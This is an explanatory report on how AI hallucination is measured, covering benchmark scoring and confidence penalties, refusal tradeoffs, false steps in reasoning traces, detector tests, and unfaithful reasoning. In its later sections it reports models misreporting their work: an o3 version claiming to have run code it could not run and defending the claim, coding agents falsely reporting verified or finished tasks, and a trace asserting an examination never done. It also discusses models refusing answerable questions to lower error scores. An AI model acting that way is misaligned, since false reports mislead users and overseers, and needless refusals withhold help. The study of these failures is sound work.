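Fable 5.1 gets about three questions right for every one it gets wrong, and no model has higher accuracy, so the 69% doesn't mean that most of its answers are invented. The figure is so high because there are few questions Fable 5.1 can't answer, and it answers most of those anyway. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, showed the same pattern, ranking first on both the index and accuracy but 15th on the hallucination measure, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

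Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It is not among the top three on net score, so its net score can't be above 46. Together, these figures mean that Argon makes very few errors but gives fully correct answers to less than half of the questions.

### Anthropic's closed-book tests

Anthropic runs similar tests on its own models and calls them closed-book because the model has no web search or reference material. Its *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model in two configurations, with more safeguards on Fable 5.1. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, a tenth of the original set, and graded each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention.

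Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, or 57 on Artificial Analysis's scale. That is slightly below the earlier Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, which roughly cancelled out in the net score. A user who minds wrong answers more than abstentions would therefore prefer Mythos 5, though someone who can easily check answers might prefer Mythos 5.1.

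Anthropic's score of 57 is 14 points above the 43 that Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 at about the same time, although the two configurations share the same weights. Chance can't easily explain the gap, since it would move a net score on 600 questions by only about 6 points in either direction. The public questions don't seem to be easier either. Across 86 models on version 1.1, Artificial Analysis found an average difference of only 0.2 points between public and private questions. One possible cause is grading, because Anthropic has no category for partial answers and may count some of them as correct. Another is Fable 5.1's safeguards, which can pass a question on biology or cybersecurity to a less capable model. Anthropic's figure is therefore best compared only with the company's figures for other Claude models.

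Anthropic also has an internal set of difficult, human-written questions called 100Q-Hard. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model got 60.1% of them right and was unsure on 12.9%. It got the remaining 27% wrong, which is 31% of the questions it attempted and 68% of those it didn't answer correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 got 41% right.

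### How right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report only accuracy. In OpenAI's paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this practice keeps models hallucinating.

The paper argues that a model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned because birthdays follow none. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from training on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

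A model could still avoid the error by saying that it doesn't know, but it tends not to because of how benchmarks are scored. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. For example, a model that guesses "September 10" for an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

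Two models could have the same knowledge and differ only in how they handle uncertainty. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, while Model B guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B would score higher on almost every benchmark. Developers optimise their models for these benchmarks, so they end up with models that behave like B.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests won't solve the problem by themselves. A developer who improves on one such test by making a model more cautious will lose points on the many benchmarks that reward guessing, so the scoring of the main benchmarks has to change.

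The arithmetic is sound, but the argument is weakest in moving from benchmark scores to model behaviour, because developers have aims besides high scores. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstains on half of SimpleQA and has slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini. Right-or-wrong scoring pressures developers to build models that guess, but doesn't force them to. Other pressures may also contribute. For example, people who rate a model's answers during training may prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance. A good test would be to train two copies of a model, one with each scoring rule, and compare how often they guess.

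The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a prominent scoreboard that combines nine tests, no longer counts accuracy alone. According to *aa intelligence index*, a page on Sebastian Raschka's website, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of version 5.0 and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. Suppose a model gives 60 right answers and 20 wrong ones and abstains on 20 questions. Its developer then makes it answer those 20 too, and it gets half of them right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, which adds 1 point to the overall index. The hallucination rate rises from 50% to 100%, which subtracts 2.5 points. The guesses would raise the model's score on an accuracy-only benchmark, but they lower its index score by 1.5 points.

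### A penalty tied to confidence

OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. Some school examinations already do this by deducting marks for wrong answers. Test designers can base the size of the deduction on a confidence threshold *t* and instruct the model to answer only if it is more than *t* sure.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model that has probability *q* of being right can expect to score

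*q* − (1 − *q*) × *k*

if it answers. The test's designer wants this to be exactly 0 when *q* equals *t*, so that a model at the threshold has no reason to prefer either option. Solving *t* − (1 − *t*) × *k* = 0 gives

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

With this penalty, the expected score from answering simplifies to (*q* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), so answering raises the expected score when *q* is above the threshold *t* and lowers it when *q* is below. A threshold of 0 carries no penalty, which is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

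Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions.

| Threshold | Penalty | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

o4-mini leads only when errors are almost free. A penalty of just 0.04 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 4%, is enough to put the two models level.

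The recalculation is somewhat unfair to both models, since their prompts didn't mention a penalty. A model might have abstained far more often if its prompt had stated a 9-point penalty for errors, so the instructions should include the threshold. AA-Omniscience only partly does this. Its index has a penalty of 1, so a model should answer when its confidence is above 50%, but the prompt states only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. That doesn't make clear whether a model should answer at 60% confidence.

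The choice of threshold also affects rankings. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of one third. In their 2025 results, GPT-5 (high) scores about −10 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about −6. The smaller penalty would reverse their order, with GPT-5 at about 14 and Haiku at about 5. The right penalty depends on the use. Half a point may suit someone collecting ideas to check later, while a pharmacist looking up a dose would want a penalty far above one point.

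The rule also assumes that a model's confidence is accurate. If the threshold is 75% and a model is right only 60% of the time when it is "80% sure", it will answer those questions and lose an average of 0.6 points on each. This loss exposes overconfidence that accuracy alone would hide, but it also means that a low score can come from a model's poor judgement of what it knows as well as from lack of knowledge.

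Better decisions about when to abstain don't necessarily require a larger model. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain from a question in that language, whereas a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. OpenAI uses the same reasoning to reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can always abstain. That is true, but a model that abstained whenever its answer was at all uncertain would be of little use.

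### Whether these tests reward refusal

Critics can object that tests of this kind mainly measure how willing a model is to refuse obscure questions. Artificial Analysis selects its questions for difficulty. One example in its grading instructions is a question about which Arkansas county contained a 79-acre farm in a court case decided in 1963. Few people will ask a chatbot this, and those who do should give it a search tool. A developer could score well by training a model to decline anything that looks like trivia, but the model might then also decline ordinary questions it could have answered.

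A model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% on Artificial Analysis's definition. Its index would also be 0, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested, but they point out that no model behaved this way. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious 65%.

That reply has since become weaker. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 1%. Artificial Analysis listed the next lowest at 12%. A 1% rate means that MiniCPM5-1B answered at most 1% of all the questions incorrectly. A model of that size is unlikely to know many of the correct answers, so it almost certainly declined nearly everything. The objection is therefore valid against the hallucination rate on its own. It is weaker against the index,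 where a model that always refuses is now far behind the leaders, which score 44 and above.

Refusing obscure questions is often the right thing to do. Per 100 SimpleQA questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 51 more times than o4-mini, with 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. If the two models know roughly the same facts, nearly all of the extra abstentions replaced errors, so users lose very little from this caution. The caution would be much harder to defend if the extra abstentions had replaced mostly right answers. Evaluators can check for this by publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together. All three rates can also be calculated from those shares.

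HalluLens, a benchmark by Bang and colleagues, separates justified refusals from unjustified ones. A refusal counts against a model when the question is drawn from Wikipedia, but not when it is about something invented. The researchers invent animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by combining parts of real names. They also have language models invent businesses, events and products, then search the web to confirm that nothing by those names exists. A model passes these questions if it declines to describe the invented thing or questions whether it exists.

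For the invented items, the useful rate is the share of all questions that the model answers as if the item were real. The rate per attempt is useless because every attempt is wrong, so it is always 100%. A model that refuses every question would score perfectly on the invented items but fail every question about Wikipedia.

Models also seem to decline questions about invented things more readily than questions about obscure real ones, as Fan and colleagues' test of both showed. A model that does well on HalluLens's invented items may therefore still guess about a rare but real medicine, where a wrong answer could do more harm.

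## False or unsupported steps in a reasoning trace

Short factual tests grade only the final answer, so a model can pass them even if its reasoning trace contains false sentences. A step in a trace is invented reasoning if it is false, doesn't follow from what comes before it, or asserts a fact that neither the prompt nor any outside source supports. The next section covers the separate question of whether the trace reflects how the model produced its answer.

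### Right answers from false steps

Suppose someone asks whether the Eiffel Tower was standing when the *Titanic* sank, and a model writes this trace:

1. The *Titanic* sank in 1912.
2. The Eiffel Tower opened in 1901 for the Paris Olympics.
3. 1901 is earlier than 1912.
4. So the tower was standing when the ship sank.

The answer is right, but step 2 is false, because the tower opened in 1889 for a world's fair. The error doesn't change the answer here, since any opening date before 1912 gives the same result. If the question had been about an event in 1895, the false date would have produced a wrong answer.

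A model can also fail a problem when every equation in its trace is true. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that this was the case in 67.1% of a model's failed first attempts at word problems. One problem mentioned 16 eggs and 3 eaten at breakfast. The model multiplied the two numbers and made no errors after that. The multiplication is invented reasoning because nothing in the problem justifies it, but a program that checks only the arithmetic will pass it.

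Some researchers think reasoning steps matter only insofar as they affect the answer. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) calls hallucination "ultimately an answer-level property" and points out that a model may vary its steps while its answer stays the same. This view is reasonable for a user who never reads the trace, but a student who reads it to learn how to solve the problem also needs the steps to be right.

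*Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a narrower definition, covering only coherent and persuasive traces with a hidden error. A language model first removed wrong answers that came from obviously flawed reasoning. Human annotators then had a limited time to find an error in each remaining trace, and a faulty trace counted as a hallucination if they missed the error. This definition suits a study of what misleads readers, but it is a poor basis for a hallucination rate because the count could depend on how carefully the annotators read.

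### Types and causes of step errors

FG-PRM, a 2024 model for grading mathematical reasoning step by step, came with an early classification of step errors into six types. A step can contradict the question, an earlier step or the user's instructions. It can also contain a faulty calculation or inference, contradict a known fact, or assert something that nobody can verify. Most of these types require a judge to compare the step with something different, so a judge who has only the trace and the question can't reliably find all six.

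In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) sort errors by cause instead. They gave 2,500 problems from a mathematical dataset to two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. When an answer was wrong, a much larger model located the hallucinated step and classified it as either conflicting with the context or stating a false fact. If the step stated a false fact, the larger model rewrote the fact as a separate question for the small model to answer. A second wrong answer meant that the small model lacked the knowledge. In nearly 70% of the hallucinated cases, the small model answered the separate question correctly.

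Hu and colleagues conclude that the surrounding reasoning caused the model to misstate facts it had learned. Chance could explain some of these cases, because a model with low confidence in a fact may get it wrong once and right the next time. Testing each fact several times in each setting would make the comparison fairer. The 70% figure covers only traces with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in all traces. Still, short factual tests may miss these errors, because a model that answers a question correctly in isolation may state the same fact wrongly in the middle of a long argument.

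### From a trace to a rate

To measure a trace, an evaluator splits it into sentences or steps, has a judge label each one, and summarises the labels in a single figure. This figure is usually the share of steps that are bad, the position of the first bad step, or the share of traces with at least one bad step. In the Eiffel Tower trace, 25% of the steps are bad and the first bad step is step 2.

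Padding a reasoning trace lowers the share of bad steps, but a longer trace is more likely to contain at least one. The same is true of claims in a long answer.

The first bad step is useful to someone who wants to know where to intervene. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, give each step *t* a label *y*ₜ, which is 1 for an incorrect step and 0 for a correct one. The first error is then

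*τ* = min{*t* : *y*ₜ = 1}

with *τ* set to infinity if the trace has no error. They treat every step after the first error as incorrect, because the model wrote it on the basis of a faulty trace. By that rule, three of the four steps about the Eiffel Tower are wrong, including the statement that 1901 is earlier than 1912. The rule makes sense for locating an error, but the same labels would exaggerate the share of false steps.

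### Labelling every sentence

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) report the highest rates, in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*. They trained six open models to answer questions, using reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer and ignored the trace. They then sampled 200 traces that led to correct answers from each model and had a language model label every sentence as hallucinated, not hallucinated, or without factual content.

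Some of the questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories and articles. The models had trained on these texts, but their prompts gave only the title and the author. The judge had the full text and labelled a sentence as hallucinated if the text did not support it. Because the prompt did not include the text, this report classes it as an outside source and the hallucinated sentences as uncorroborated claims inside a trace.

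The other questions came from TriviaQA, the general-knowledge set that Jamshidi also used. The judge had no reference text for these questions, and Atmakuru and Goyal did not let it search the web because checking every sentence would have cost too much. The trivia labels therefore depend on the judge's own knowledge.

| Model | Hallucinated sentences, QuALITY | Hallucinated sentences, TriviaQA |
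|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.2% of 408 | 41.9% of 2,287 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.8% of 478 | 32.2% of 2,620 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.8% of 575 | 26.9% of 2,642 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.5% of 515 | 28.5% of 2,411 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 53.7% of 549 | 38.9% of 2,514 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 54.9% of 574 | 46.2% of 1,791 |

A test that graded only the final answers would find no errors in any of these traces.

The rates are lower on TriviaQA, but the traces are much longer. Qwen3-4B wrote 959 hallucinated sentences on TriviaQA and 205 on QuALITY. If the two samples have the same number of traces, a TriviaQA trace contains nearly five times as many hallucinated sentences on average.

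These figures probably overstate how often such models hallucinate in ordinary use. The sample came from traces that Atmakuru and Goyal had used to collect false facts for their main experiment. They had excluded every question that a model answered correctly in all eight attempts, so the easiest questions are missing. The sample may also leave out traces in which they found nothing false.

The denominator is uncertain too, because Atmakuru and Goyal don't explain whether sentences without factual content count towards the total. A trace with 5 hallucinated sentences, 5 supported ones and 10 remarks such as "Let me think" has a hallucination rate of 25% if the remarks count and 50% if they don't.

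No one checked the sentence labels by hand either. One of the researchers reviewed 200 trivia facts that the pipeline had marked as false and agreed with 98% of those judgments. But a web search had already confirmed that those facts were false, while the sentence labels had no such confirmation.

### Errors the model corrects

Atmakuru and Goyal print a trace in which a model answers a question about the island between the two largest waterfalls at Niagara. The model first writes that the two largest are "probably the Horseshoe and the Bridal Veil Falls", then corrects this to the Horseshoe and American Falls, and gives the right answer, Goat Island. Later it adds that the Niagara Falls Suspension Bridge connects to Goat Island. It never corrects this claim, but the historic bridge of that name crossed the gorge to Canada, downstream of the falls.

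The claim about the bridge is clearly a false step. The claim about the Bridal Veil Falls is a less clear case, because a reader who finishes the trace will not believe it and the word "probably" marks it as a guess. Reasoning traces are also partly meant for trying out ideas and rejecting them. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every false statement might suppress the habits that help models with mathematics and code.

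Their main experiment gives a reason to count corrected errors anyway. They turned false facts from the traces into multiple-choice questions that offered each false fact as an option, then tested versions of each model saved during training. The model chose a false fact more often after training had rewarded the trace containing it. On TriviaQA, this rate rose by 3.3 to 5.0 percentage points for facts the model had retracted and by 3.4 to 5.0 points for facts it had let stand. The rate hardly changed for false facts from traces that training never rewarded.

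Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that a model that picks a false option might not write the same falsehood unprompted. A manual check found that about one in ten labels marking claims as retracted or unretracted was wrong, which would hide part of any difference between the two groups. Still, the result suggests that correcting an error in the trace doesn't cancel its effect on training.

Errors that the model later corrects in a reasoning trace matter to a developer who plans to train on the traces, but much less to someone reading a single one. Evaluators should therefore report corrected errors separately from errors that the model lets stand. For a reader, a suggestion that the model clearly presents as a guess and then rejects shouldn't count as a false step.

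### How errors spread through long traces

Figures in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) show that the choice can halve the rate. The researchers wrote questions about Requests for Comments, the documents that specify how internet protocols work. Some questions were sound, and others contained about three planted errors. The researchers generated five answers to each question and kept only questions whose answers largely agreed, so that they could compare consistent hallucinations with consistently correct answers.

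| Average per trace | Correct answers | Hallucinated, sound question | Hallucinated, planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 36.8 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Share of claims hallucinated | 0.7% | 12.8% | 18.1% |
| Position of a hallucinated claim | 11.5 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| Times the model reconsiders a claim | 4.4 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Hedging words such as "perhaps" | 16.9 | 37.1 | 25.7 |

These figures show that even in traces with a hallucinated answer, more than four-fifths of the claims are sound. They do not measure how often the model hallucinates in general, because Lu and colleagues selected the cases by outcome.

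In the hallucinated traces for sound questions, the model adopted 46% of its own false claims, corrected 42% and rejected 13%. Counting only the adopted claims lowers the rate from 12.8% to about 5.8%. The answers were still hallucinated, even though the model corrected or rejected more than half of its false claims.

The model corrected or rejected about three-quarters of the planted errors, but it also introduced about five false claims of its own per trace and adopted more than half of those. In some traces it recognised the mistake in the question but still made up further facts that agreed with the question. The researchers generated 863 questions with planted errors, and only 92 passed their filter as cases in which the model rejected the error.

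Lu and colleagues conclude that reconsidering earlier claims amplifies hallucination. The table is weak evidence for this, because hard questions could cause both more doubt and more errors. The hallucinated traces are also longer, which accounts for part of the difference. On sound questions, the model reconsidered about 2.1 times as often per trace when its answer was hallucinated as when it was correct, but only about 1.5 times as often per claim.

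In a more informative experiment, they edited traces at chosen points and had the model continue from there. The model accepted 72% of the edits to hallucinated traces, but the edits reversed the hallucination in only 22.5% of cases. Early edits affected the later reasoning more than late ones. Finding the first bad step is therefore useful, but correcting it often leaves the answer wrong because the model then makes new errors.

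### Whether detectors judge the reasoning

Checking long traces by hand is slow, so researchers have built automatic detectors, some of which are meant to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. A detector can look successful without judging the reasoning, because checking only whether a model gives different answers on repeated attempts is often enough to predict which answers are wrong.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, designed a control for this. They sampled ten traces per question from each of five models and edited them in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, while REMOVE deletes the steps that state the answer. Each response keeps its original label, so one that was wrong before the edit still counts as wrong. A detector that relies on the reasoning should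 do about as well after either edit as before.

The performance measure was AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50%. When the correct answer replaced every original one, two detectors based on agreement between answers scored exactly 50% for every model and test, because the replacement removed all the information they used.

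RACE is a more revealing case because it was built to assess reasoning. It combines measures of how consistent the reasoning is across attempts, how coherent each trace is, how uncertain the answer is, and how well the reasoning fits the answer. The table compares it with TRACT, the researchers' own detector. The first four rows are for Gemma-3-27B, and the last averages the published figures for all five models.

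| Test | RACE, answer replaced | RACE, answer removed | TRACT, answer replaced | TRACT, answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking swapped objects | 76.2% | 54.7% | 77.0% | 77.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 24.3% | 59.0% | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 36.9% | 70.0% | 79.7% | 79.6% |
| Causal reasoning | 60.6% | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| All models and tests | 53.1% | 59.7% | 67.2% | 68.0% |

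RACE's score on the science questions changes by 35 points between the two edits, even though both have the same reasoning. When the correct answer is in place, RACE does much worse than guessing because it tends to rate the right responses as more suspicious than the wrong ones.

FORCE is a somewhat unfair test of RACE, because a detector that checks whether the answer fits the derivation should react when a correct answer follows a faulty derivation. Removing the answer is a fairer test. RACE averages about 60% on it, so it has only a modest ability to tell right from wrong responses by their reasoning.

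TRACT's stability is unimpressive because it deletes the answer announcement before scoring, so neither edit affects it much. Its scores for individual models and tests range from 45% to 84%. It counts features such as question marks and hedging words, and measures how far separate attempts converge on the same vocabulary, but it doesn't check whether any step is true. Lu and colleagues' counts support the idea that hallucinated traces contain more hedging on average, but TRACT can't detect a false date in a confident sentence.

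A more basic limit of the control is that its labels depend on the final answer. A trace like the one about the Eiffel Tower counts as correct, so a detector that flagged its false date would lose points. The test therefore measures whether a detector can predict a wrong answer from the reasoning, not whether it can find false steps. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the edits as necessary checks that don't prove a detector verifies the logic.

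Irrelevant text can also change a detector's verdict. In one example from *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), a detector gave a long but valid solution to a mathematics problem a score of 0.77, wrongly suggesting a hallucination. Removing 71% of the steps as noise lowered the score to 0.28. In a second example, the solution contained an arithmetic error, and removing 70% of its 84 steps raised the score from 0.41 to 0.86. These two chosen examples show that wordiness can affect the score for a whole trace, but they don't establish how often this happens.

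Some errors leave no sign in the trace for a detector to find. The detector in *Detection Is Not Enough* flagged 12% of the failures in which the model correctly carried out a wrong plan, but 18.3% of correct traces. A judge needs evidence from outside the trace, such as a separate solution to the same problem, to catch a plan that doesn't fit the question.

### Who can read the traces

All of these measurements require the full text of the trace, which some developers don't provide. OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw trace when it launched o1 in 2024, and Google and Anthropic adopted summaries in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. DeepSeek showed R1's trace in full. Anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model, such as those in the Qwen and Olmo families or OpenAI's GPT-OSS, can also read its full trace. These policies date from each model's release and may change.

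The sentence-level rates above therefore come from small open models, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the leading closed models do better. A summary of the trace can't replace the original, because it may leave out a false step or a correction, and the model that writes it may add an error. Outsiders also can't calculate a sentence-level rate from a summary, because it doesn't show how many sentences the original contained.

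When a model's traces are hidden, outsiders can't repeat the experiments either. Lu and colleagues had to edit a trace and have the model continue from it, and Vectara could test R1's reasoning in V3's prompt only because DeepSeek made that reasoning available. Researchers can ask a closed model to write out its steps in its answer, but those steps may differ from the hidden trace. A developer that wants to keep its traces private could still let outside evaluators label a random sample and publish the counts.

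## Reasoning that misreports how the answer was reached

A reasoning trace can mislead even when everything in it about the outside world is true. It may describe a search or calculation the model never performed, or contain a correct derivation that played no part in producing the answer. A judge can detect an invented search by comparing the trace with a log of the model's actions. No log records how the model arrived at its answer, so researchers have to infer that from experiments.

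### Actions that never happened

Suppose a coding assistant finishes a job with the message "I fixed the date bug, ran all 40 tests and confirmed that the program works on Windows." A log of every command shows that it edited the right file and ran the 40 tests but ran nothing on a Windows machine, so it invented the Windows check.

Comparing a model's claims with its log works well for tool use, because a model can only search or run code by sending a request that other software carries out. If the log has no search request, the search did not happen. The comparison works less well for a claim like "I double-checked the sum", since a model can check a sum without a tool. Partial actions are also hard to judge, such as when a model opens only the first page of a report and claims to have read the report.

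Transluce, a non-profit lab that studies AI systems, found in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often described actions it could not have taken. The model had no tool for running code, but it claimed to have run programs, in one case on a MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT. It also tended to defend these claims when users questioned them. In another case, o3 read some documents in 36 seconds but told the user that it had needed a whole weekend.

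The weekend claim has no benefit for the model, since the user would have preferred 36 seconds. But a person given the same job might truthfully have written it, so imitation of human text is a likely explanation. A false report that all tests passed, by contrast, makes unfinished work look finished, so training that rewards work for looking complete could encourage it.

OpenAI ran two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra misreports its work. The first counts misleading statements in final responses to coding tasks, such as false claims that the model completed an action, had access to a tool, verified its work or was still working in the background. The second uses tasks that would normally require a web search but makes the search tool unavailable, and the model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 4 times as often as Astra on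 the first test and about 10 times as often on the second.

These ratios don't show how common the failures are. A fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10%, or 0.4% against 0.1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty, and it ran both tests without the standard instructions meant to prevent such behaviour in its products. Both models should therefore do better in normal use. On updated versions of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 8 times as often as GPT-6 Sol on one and nearly 16 times as often on the other. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol to the system card later in September. Because the tests had changed, the larger ratios don't show that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

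A model also fails the search test if it answers from memory without mentioning that the tool is missing, even though it has not claimed to have searched. The failure rate therefore probably overstates how often models invent a search.

Both tests check only the final message, so they don't show what the trace contained. The trace may have accurately recorded that the tests never ran, while the message claimed that they passed. Anyone reading the trace could then have caught the false report. Or the trace may already have contained the invented test run, and the message repeated it. A model could also invent a search in its trace, leave it out of the message and pass the coding test. OpenAI could distinguish these cases because it has the full traces and already judges them when it looks for misbehaviour in simulations of its internal coding work.

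Sometimes the trace is the only record of how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition problem that asks for which positive integers *n* the equation 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, found a solution for *n* = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The final answer, *n* = 1, is right, but the trace contains no such examination. In a separate chat, the same model judged the deduction obviously invalid.

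Arcuschin and colleagues searched for steps like this in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. A language model flagged candidates, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. In all three pairs tested, the model that reasons at length before answering took fewer of these shortcuts than the ordinary model from the same developer. The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems rather than appearing at random. When the researchers generated new answers to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one again, against a baseline of 18.8%.

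A log can show that a search never took place, but not that a model did no unwritten work on a problem. Claude could in principle have examined the constraints internally. That is unlikely here because a general proof is hard to carry out without writing it down, but unwritten work is harder to rule out on easier problems.

### Removing one sentence at a time

The most direct way to test whether a reasoning step produced the answer is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes two studies from 2023 that altered reasoning traces, for example by cutting them short or inserting errors. The models often still reached the same answer.

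Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, applied this idea to 16 models. They had a model write out its steps, removed one sentence, and asked for the answer again from what remained. They repeated this for every sentence. Let *y* be the original answer, *y*₋ᵢ the answer with sentence *i* removed, and *n* the number of sentences. Then

necessity = (number of sentences for which *y*₋ᵢ ≠ *y*) / *n*

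They also showed the model each sentence alone. Sufficiency is the share of sentences from which the model recovered the original answer. The table gives some of the results, as percentages, for judging whether short reviews are positive or negative and for solving school-level word problems.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
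|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" reasoning, but that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depend on the steps they write.

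The figures for o4-mini are hard to accept at face value. Each review is classified as either positive or negative, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Given one sentence, o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time. The model probably often returned neither label when it received a fragment, and the test counted that as a different answer. If so, its high necessity score mostly reflects how it responds to fragments.

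A similar problem affects Kimi-K2.5. It solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without them, which Basu and Chakraborty take as evidence that it can't work without writing out its reasoning. They tried three stricter prompts to rule out a formatting problem, and Kimi scored 0% on both the mathematics and the reviews each time. But guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so the zeros suggest that Kimi wasn't returning usable answers.

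OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning traces of closed models such as GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, so for these models the sentences can't have come from those traces either. The test instead covers steps written for the reader, possibly after the model had already reached its answer in the hidden trace.

### Why an unchanged answer proves little

Suppose the question is how much change Ana gets from £50 after buying three tickets at £12 each, and the model writes:

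1. Three tickets cost 3 × 12 = 36.
2. Check: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36.
3. 50 − 36 = 14.
4. The change is £14.

Deleting any one of these lines leaves the answer at £14. The total in step 1 also appears in steps 2 and 3, and the answer in step 3 also appears in step 4. Necessity is therefore zero, and by this test the whole trace is decorative. Yet the model may have needed step 1 to write step 3. Deleting step 1 afterwards doesn't reveal this, because step 3 already contains the result.

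DeepSeek-V3.2 may be a real case of this. Writing out its steps raised its accuracy on the mathematics problems by 55 percentage points, but removing a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this pattern "scaffolding" and infer that the content of the individual steps doesn't matter. But the same figures would result if each step mattered when the model wrote it and later steps repeated its result.

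Basu and Chakraborty try to refute the objection with a calculation. They argue that if a model has *k* independent routes to its answer, each sufficient by itself, removing one step can disrupt at most one route, so necessity is at most 1/*k*. GPT-5.4's necessity on the reviews is 0.1%, which means that *k* is at most 1,000. But they write that *k* must be at least 1,000, call so many routes implausible, and reject redundancy as an explanation.

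The inequality sets an upper limit of 1,000 routes, not a lower limit, and two are enough to explain the result. With two complete routes, removing a step from one leaves the other intact, so the answer never changes and necessity is zero.

The second route may not appear in the trace. One review contains the words "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote five steps explaining why that is negative. It could have read the answer directly from the review. If so, the steps were unnecessary, but they were still reasonable observations about the review.

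*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) deals with part of the problem by using a True Thinking Score, which averages the effect of disturbing a step when the other steps are intact and when they are disturbed too. In the ticket example, disturbing step 1 has no effect while steps 2 and 3 are intact, but may have a large effect once they are damaged, so step 1 gets some credit. In practice, the two effects do differ for the same step. By this measure, about 35% of the steps in Kimi-K2.6's traces are decorative. The one-sentence test would put the figure for Kimi-K2.5 on mathematics at nearly 99%. The models and problems differ, but redundancy would produce a gap in this direction.

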